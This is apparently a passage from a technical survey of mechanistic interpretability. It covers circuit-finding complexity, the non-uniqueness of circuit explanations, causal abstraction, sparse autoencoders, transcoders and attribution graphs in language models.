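Researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for small groups of parts that no working circuit can leave out entirely. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each group, so the size of the smallest set that does this is a lower bound on circuit size. Finding this set is itself an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often manage it. In some runs, the circuit found by greedy search matched the lower bound, so no smaller one could exist.

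These guarantees fall between local and global sufficiency because they cover regions around chosen inputs rather than all inputs. The networks are small and come from a verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Their method allows stronger claims about small networks, but finding a circuit remains computationally hard.

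### Explaining a decision by its inputs

The same kind of difficulty affects explanations based only on a network's inputs and outputs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that uses a program to reject papers. One explanation is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Another is a sufficient reason, such as "it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points", which guarantees rejection whatever else is in the paper. A third is the number of ways to fill in the remaining features, once some are fixed, that would lead to acceptance.

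Researchers compared three types of model with on-off inputs. Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. #P-complete problems are the counting versions of problems in NP, such as "How many settings turn the lamp on?"

| Explanation | Decision diagram | Single threshold unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
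| Number of accepted completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first two questions are easy for a single threshold unit because each input has a separate effect on the sum. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 1, all three inputs are on, and the unit turns on when the sum reaches 4. The heaviest input is a sufficient reason by itself, since 5 is above the threshold. To turn the unit off with the fewest changes, we switch off the inputs in order of weight, starting with the heaviest. Switching off the first leaves 4, which is still enough, and switching off the second leaves 1, which turns the unit off. Hidden units make inputs interact, so ranking the inputs by weight no longer works.

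Barceló and colleagues propose calling one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. They don't claim this is the right definition, and their table doesn't consistently rank decision diagrams above or below threshold units. They also prove that some questions are harder for deeper networks. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even without depth, though depth may add to the difficulty.

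In the preprint *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when engineers can permanently remove an input without changing any of a system's decisions. They can keep an unnecessary input without proving anything, but to remove it they must show that it never affects a decision. For a system described by a compact program, checking this is coNP-complete even with only two possible actions. If some combinations of inputs can never occur, different sets of inputs may each be enough to determine the decisions. For example, if two hazard sensors always agree, engineers can keep either one and remove the other. In such cases, choosing a set within a budget becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

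Simas also measured the gap between test data and all possible inputs, using a decision tree that classified handwritten digits from 16 blocks of pixels, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the tree's decisions on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed for all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Many of those inputs wouldn't look like handwriting, so requiring a match on all of them may be stricter than a user needs.

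This audit was possible because the tree has only 121 leaves, each covering a simple range of block values. Simas compared the 7,260 pairs of leaves instead of trying billions of inputs. Simas points out that choosing inputs is a different problem from choosing a circuit, but the example still shows how known structure can make an enormous check manageable.

### Do worst-case proofs apply to trained networks?

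Hardness proofs show that no fast method works on every network. The party network has hand-set weights that encode a puzzle, and training might never produce anything like it. SAT solvers are useful because many practical problems are much easier than the worst case.

Adolfi and colleagues answer that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which special properties would make the search easy. Worst-case analysis therefore shows what is possible without further assumptions. They accept that trained networks could have such properties, but they think the experimental evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

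This evidence is suggestive at best. Poor circuits could also result from a badly chosen ablation value or a weak search method, even if better circuits were easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues go further, saying experiments suggest that the worst case "captures a lower bound on real-world complexity". But a worst case normally sets an upper limit on how hard typical cases are, and the proofs don't rule out that circuits in trained networks are much easier to find.

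Their approximation results partly answer the objection by ruling out methods that fail in only a small number of cases. But a method could fail on a vast number of possible networks and still succeed on the ones that training produces. The proofs also require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, while practical methods usually accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues list this looser requirement as worth studying.

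The proofs show that any fast, general method for finding the smallest faithful circuit must rely on some special property of trained networks. Anyone who promises such a method should state that property so that others can test for it. Redundancy is one candidate, because a search has more chances to succeed in a network with many working circuits, though redundancy also leaves researchers with competing explanations.

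### When no algorithm exists

An undecidable problem is one that no program can solve in every case, however long it runs. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, define reverse engineering in a way that can make it undecidable. They start from the idea that people who understand a system can fix it. Under their definition, someone who has reverse engineered a network must be able to produce a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that achieves it. The program must be short so that it can't just store the answer for every case.

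No algorithm can reverse engineer every network if units can store infinitely many different values, such as any fraction. Such networks can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the proof can use Rice's theorem. This theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A reverse-engineering algorithm would contradict the theorem. It could find the interventions needed to give a network a certain behaviour, and it would return "none" exactly when the network already had that behaviour. The proof works even with no limit on the program's length.

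The result has little direct bearing on the networks engineers run, because computers store each activation with a fixed number of bits. Gurushankar and Grover note that the problem is decidable when units have finitely many values. Someone could then check every case in principle, but 1,000 units with 16 bits each have 2^16,000 possible states, so the obstacle for real networks is the amount of computation.

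Gurushankar and Grover also doubt that the smallest set of interventions matters much for artificial networks. Their definition comes from neuroscience, where each intervention may require surgery, while an engineer can change a million weights as easily as one.

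## Why one network admits many explanations

Finding a circuit that passes every test doesn't settle how the network works if other circuits would also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests ever rule out all but one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. A parameter is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together determine its value. Suppose we fit the formula y = (a + b)x and find a slope of 5. The values a = 2 and b = 3 fit perfectly, but so do a = 1 and b = 4, and more data will never distinguish between them. If we learn from another source that a is 1, then b must be 4. An explanation of a network is likewise identifiable if the accepted criteria rule out every conflicting explanation. Méloux and colleagues say that two explanations conflict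 if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Interchange interventions

Many researchers test explanations using causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for interpretability research, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

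The standard test is the interchange intervention, which applies patching to the network and the algorithm at the same time. It requires a mapping from each variable in the algorithm to the corresponding units in the network.

1. Run both on one input, the source, and record the variable's value and the activations of its units.
2. Run both on another input, the base, but put the recorded values in place of the usual ones.
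3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all base and source pairs for which they agree.

One algorithm for exclusive-or checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. In the original exclusive-or network, h1 corresponds to "at least one" and h2 to "both". With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping "both" changes h2 to 1 in the network and leaves h1 at 1, so h1 − h2 is 0 and the output is 0. In the algorithm, the same swap makes "both" true and leaves "at least one" true, so the answer is also 0. The outputs agree for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, whichever of the two variables we swap, so the accuracy is 1.

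The test can also reject an algorithm. Suppose we claim that h1 stands for "only the first input is on" and h2 for "only the second", and that the output is 1 if either is true. With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, replacing the base value of h1 with its source value turns h1 on, and the network outputs 1. But "only the first input is on" is false for (0, 1), so the algorithm outputs 0. The claim is wrong for this network, although it is right for the alternative exclusive-or network.

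### Counting every explanation

Finding the best circuit in a large network is computationally hard, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could check every possibility. They trained one network to compute exclusive-or. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They then followed two strategies.

The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. The researchers tested every circuit by removing the rest of the network, and called a circuit perfect if it made no errors. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to label every unit with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. The circuits averaged 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

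The second strategy picks an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for exclusive-or and tried every way of mapping each algorithm's variables to groups of units. Not counting mappings that were part of a larger one, they found 159 minimal mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. These included some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

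They repeated the experiment with many networks and four logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. The true numbers for the first strategy are higher, because the researchers only tried circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

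Networks still had multiple explanations after better training. Training them to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only slightly. Adding noise to the inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits but gave each one many more interpretations. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

Both counts fell somewhat when the researchers trained networks with three units in each hidden layer on more gates at once, up to four, and didn't change significantly beyond that. A likely reason is that a network with several tasks has fewer spare units. Large language models have far more units than these networks, which would tend to raise the counts, but they also perform far more tasks, which would tend to lower them. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

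Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. The whole network had too many circuits to list, so they split it at the first layer of three units and searched only the last part. That part had 3,209 perfect circuits on the activations it received from the rest of the network. Joining any of these to the complete first part gives a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 too.

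This is good evidence that real images and a larger network don't by themselves make circuits unique. But the part the researchers searched was as small as the earlier networks, and distinguishing zeros from ones is an easy task. The test doesn't show how many circuits the large layers contain, or whether circuits become more or less ambiguous with scale. The researchers also counted only circuits, so the test doesn't show how many algorithms would match the network.

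### Are the rivals really different?

Some rival explanations are the same explanation in different words. In another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found perfect mappings for four. One was "at least one input is on, and not both", and another was "it is not the case that both are on or neither is". These two use the same two units and differ only in which activations count as 1. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so the four describe only two algorithms.

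Other competing explanations assign different functions to the same unit. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from this network. In half of them, one first-layer unit is labeled "not both" and another "neither", and in the other half the labels are swapped. This can happen because activations are graded, so the interpreter has to choose which values count as 0 and which count as 1. Suppose a network has two hidden units, u and v, and outputs 1 when u − v is at least 0.3.

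| Inputs on | u | v | u − v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we set the threshold at 0.5 for both units, u means "at least one" and v means "both". If we set it at 0.9 for u and 0.1 for v, u means "both" and v means "at least one". Either way, the output is 1 exactly when "at least one" is true and "both" is false, so both readings fit every row.

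An interchange intervention separates the two readings. If the network runs on (1, 1) but u is given its value from (1, 0), which is 0.8, then u − v is −0.2 and the output is 0. On the first reading, "at least one" (u) and "both" (v) are still true, so the output should be 0. The second reading is wrong, because on that reading "both" has become false while "at least one" is still true, so the output should be 1.

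The first strategy checked labels against the activations without swapping any, so many of its interpretations might fail a swapping test. The second strategy swapped activations and still found 159 mappings, so it is better evidence of a real problem.

### When the mapping does the work

So far, each variable has corresponded to a group of units. But networks often spread a feature across many units, as in superposition, so researchers also map variables to new coordinates, which they compute by applying a reversible function to a layer's activations. They swap some of these coordinates between runs, then convert the result back to activations. The function is usually a rotation, because researchers assume that networks represent features as directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues,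 2025) examines what happens without it.

For example, suppose a hidden layer only copies the inputs x1 and x2, and later layers compute exclusive-or. We replace x1 with a new coordinate, V, which is 1 when exactly one input is on, and keep x2. This change is reversible, because x1 is 1 exactly when V and x2 differ. Take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and replace the base's V with the source's. This gives V = 1 and x2 = 0, which convert back to x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so the network outputs 1. An algorithm that had already computed the answer at this layer would also output 1. The outputs agree for all 16 pairs, so the test indicates that the layer has computed exclusive-or, although it only copied the inputs and the computation took place in our change of coordinates.

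Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem is very general. If the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
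- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second condition means that each layer still contains all the information in the input. A complicated enough function can therefore recover the input from the activations, calculate whatever variable the algorithm uses, and produce new activations that lead to the right output.

The theorem shows that such a function exists, but researchers might be unable to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to act as the change of coordinates. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested determines the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. It matched Pythia language models perfectly even when the models still had random weights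 and could not perform the task.

The results with rotations were more sensible. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the match improved as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. This suggests that rotations are the right restriction, though Sutter and colleagues note that they have no formal argument for it. Other researchers have strong evidence that networks represent some features non-linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only rotations may miss those features, but if they allow any function, they can find almost any algorithm.

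Testing on new data can rule out some of these explanations. When Sutter and colleagues trained the change of coordinates on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. The function had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of learning how the model handles names in general. In their other experiments, however, the functions worked on inputs held back from training, so passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is right.

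### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers also get different answers when they look for features. A sparse autoencoder (explained in the next section) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large learned set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model. Each pair used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random initial weights.

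"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best available counterpart in another. It counted a pair as shared if the two features had similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back. By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

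The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each autoencoder appeared in none of the others. A single autoencoder therefore probably misses many features that a person would recognise.

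Overlap was higher between autoencoders that had fewer features, were trained for longer or used an older design, and earlier researchers had found over 90% overlap between small autoencoders of that older design. One-to-one pairing may also exaggerate the disagreement. If one autoencoder has a feature for words beginning with L and another has separate features for "lion" and other such words, the pairing could count them as unshared even though they describe the same activity at different levels of detail. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

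More data or random seeds cannot resolve every such choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their directions are a and b, they appear in the activations only as the sum a + b, which could equally be the direction of a single feature.

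### Rival circuits in language models

Studies have found similar ambiguity in trained language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying word frequency and repeating each extraction three times.

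In the largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits extracted with words from the same frequency range shared on average only 38% of their combined connections. Connections found only in circuits for one frequency range also helped with words from other ranges. When the researchers added them to the connections found in every circuit, performance on the other ranges improved 81% to 97% as much as on the original range. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that these circuits are different samples of one mechanism.

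To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components. The same tests correctly found two mechanisms. Their conclusion about copying is therefore well supported, but it concerns a narrow task whose main mechanism researchers already knew.

Other circuits do differ. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers extract and test circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different versions of a task sometimes worked poorly on the other versions, which suggests that a model can use different mechanisms for examples that people would group together. In that case, two circuits might both be right because they explain different mechanisms.

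Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons. To answer one question, the model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba, though the final answer was "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model was asked only for the main character. The model then answered "Simba". Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz tried them all, for this question and about ten others in each of three models. The whole group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions across the models. On 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

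The subsets were more often interchangeable when the model was less confident in its original answer, which may mean that many small disturbances could change that answer. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the original answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. These results show that a group of neurons can be sufficient without being unique, but they are weaker evidence that the model has several complete mechanisms for the same question.

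### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that rival explanations may be compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because people can always describe a circuit at a different level of abstraction. At one extreme, the circuit is an interpretation of itself. The matching formulas for exclusive-or and the copying circuits support this reply. Redundancy does too, because if two units do the same job, "this circuit is enough" and "that circuit is enough" are both true. The two claims conflict only if each circuit is described as the only one, and Méloux and colleagues found that researchers usually describe circuits that way.

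This reply doesn't cover every case. If a unit's activation means "at least one" in one explanation and "both" in another, the unit has different roles in the two explanations, even though they are at the same level of abstraction. The reply also doesn't address the mappings of Sutter and colleagues, which matched an algorithm to models that could not yet perform the task.

Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about patching in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that an intervention might work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered, among other things,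 that the resulting explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model.

The evidence supports this reply only for uses that researchers have tested. Unlike the two versions of mechanics, which give the same predictions for every experiment, the two readings of u and v give the same predictions for all normal inputs but different ones for an intervention. An engineer who planned to control the network by changing u would need to know which reading was right. Likewise, a change of coordinates that works for familiar names but fails for new ones is a poor basis for control.

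The third reply is that stricter or more varied tests will rule out the rival explanations, and there is good evidence that they rule out many. In one of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to 0 reduced a small model's preference for the correct capital city over a wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This would normally count as evidence that the 12 neurons help to recall capitals, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about a particular city.

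Testing whether a model uses the same circuit across similar problems can also be informative. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) compared the importance of each connection in Gemma 2 2B across addition problems of different lengths. The model used noticeably different circuits depending on whether the first or the second number was longer. A general method for addition should not depend on the order, but in some cases reversing the order changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes requiring a guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the examples used to find it change slightly.

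None of these tests has been shown to leave only one explanation, and some are hard to satisfy together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are consistent across inputs but similar for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary across inputs. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

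Statisticians usually deal with an unidentifiable parameter by adding an assumption, such as that a is 1. Interpretability researchers make such assumptions too, but often without saying so. *Position* (2026) argues that they should state them whenever they make a causal claim. Someone who patches a circuit typically assumes that the circuit includes every relevant pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that it recovers the model's own features rather than one of many equally good alternatives. Stating these assumptions shows other researchers what they would have to check, though it doesn't make an explanation unique.

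## Tracing computation through learned features

If a network stores its features in superposition, its units are the wrong parts to study. Many researchers therefore try to learn the features first and then describe the network in terms of them instead of its units.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It comes from a family of methods called dictionary learning, which neuroscientists developed to analyse recordings of neurons, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It usually has many more features than the layer has units. For a list of activations x, it computes

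f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f says how active each feature is, and x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x from those features. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training reduces

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at 0 on any input, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

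Suppose a layer has two units, and an autoencoder has learned features A, B and C with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The table compares four ways of describing the activations (3, 4) when λ is 0.1.

| Active features | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C at 4.95 | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

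A and B together reconstruct the activations exactly, and so does C alone, but the penalty is lower for C. The penalty also pushes C's value slightly too low, an error that researchers call shrinkage. More seriously, the autoencoder would use C even if the network had computed A and B separately and its later layers used them separately, because training rewards short descriptions of the activations whether or not they match the ones the network uses.

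To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly. They often ask a language model to suggest a label.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how a block of neurons turns its input into its output. Connecting features in different layers therefore still means tracing them through polysemantic neurons. A transcoder avoids this because it can replace the block. It uses the block's input to activate a few features, then uses those features to predict the block's output.

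Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of the block at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output of the block at layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ_(k ≤ l) W_(k→l) a_k

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_(k→l) contains the directions they write at layer l. Training again reduces the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. This penalty passes each activation through tanh, which levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. That weakens the incentive for shrinkage.

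Letting a feature write to several layers makes the resulting circuits shorter. In one example about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and if the model really works that way, the cross-layer version hides it.

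Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active on each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%, with 88 active on each token. Training such transcoders takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip.

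### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output token for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the transcoder's errors. Ameisen and colleagues build and test these graphs as follows.

1. They put the transcoder in place of the model's blocks of neurons, which gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had picked prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.
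2. They run the original model on the prompt they want to explain and record how far the transcoder's reconstruction misses at every layer and token. Adding these errors back as constants makes the replacement's output on this prompt match the original's exactly.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much information each head takes from each earlier token, at the values they had in the original model. They do the same with the numbers that LayerNorm divides by. One feature's contribution to a later feature's input is then proportional to its activation.
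4. They calculate each edge as A = a·w. Here a is the activation of the earlier feature, and w adds up all the direct routes from it to the later feature, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
5. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".
7. They change the activations of some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

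A graph with a single feature F shows how the errors enter. Suppose an input token contributes 1.6 to F's input and an error contributes 0.4, so F has an activation of 2. If the weight from F to the output token is 1.5, F adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the output token's score. A second error adds 1, bringing the score to 4. F therefore accounts for 75% of the score, and the input token accounts for 80% of F's input.

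The replacement score is the share of influence that can be followed from the prompt to the output without meeting an error. Here it is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Here it is (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 1.75 = 0.77. Scores were similar for a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Separate transcoders for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

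Pruning usually removes about 90% of a graph's nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features. They do this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

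The graph contained both routes. In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activated features that promote saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for saying a capital together activated features that promote "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" connected directly to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited groups of features in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group reduced the activity of the "Texas" group but barely affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that were not capitals. In the most direct test of the intermediate step, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

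Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. When researchers intervene on a feature, they hold the outputs of the neuron blocks fixed up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effects on other features must agree with the graph, because both come from the same weights. The drop in the "Texas" features may therefore be partly automatic. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much better evidence, because the procedure doesn't guarantee the model's final answer. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as the most important check, and they chose their labels and groups before running the tests.

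Setting a group of features to 0, as in an ordinary ablation, often wasn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their usual values. They suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiment shows that the model can use an intermediate representation of Texas to answer the question, but not how much of the answer normally comes from that route rather than the direct one.

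The graph for 36 + 59 also showed parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The last-digit path seems to be separate from the others, but this account of how it works is not exact.

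Arithmetic is also a good test of labels, because researchers can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when a feature is active. This showed that several labels based on samples of ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal.

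### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are a selection from that quarter. They found features for a planned rhyme before the line began in only about half of the rhyming poems they studied.

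Errors can hide the computation a graph is meant to explain. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Freezing attention patterns leaves another gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the attention heads attended to it, which is what needs explaining in this example.

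A graph of active features also leaves out features whose inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to know that the "can't answer" features would have been active without this suppression. Researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

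The features may also be more specific than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to divide such concepts more finely. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem on a single prompt, but makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on another prompt.

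### A good imitation with a different mechanism

A transcoder could reproduce a block's output perfectly but compute it differently, as the alternative exclusive-or network does with the original's output. Across the four possible inputs, the original's hidden units are on four times in total and the alternative's twice. A transcoder trained to imitate the original would therefore have a lower sparsity penalty if it learned the alternative. It would match every output and its features would be easy to label, but they would misdescribe how the original computes those outputs.

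Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. They also ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influences in the graph.

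The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses and are fairly reliable for steps a few layers apart, but long chains need separate tests. The researchers tested these chains coarsely, usually by changing whole groups of features and reporting the layer range with the largest effect.

### Explaining where attention looks

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. A head decides where to look by computing a score for each earlier position. The score multiplies the activations at the current position (the query) by a matrix W and by the activations at the earlier position (the key). If each set of activations is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

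score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j (u_iᵀ W v_j)

where q_i and k_j are the activations of the features and u_i and v_j are their directions. Further terms cover constants and reconstruction errors. With 200 active features at each position, there are 40,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to features on "Sally" that marked it as a name, specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads earlier in the model had moved the information about "Aunt" onto "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what the important heads could match, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to change 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which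 suggests that other heads normally compensate.

The method also helped explain how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because "B" appeared in the prompt. The extended version showed that some attention heads attended to "correct answer" features on the option 1945, and the model's choice changed when the researchers moved these features to other options.

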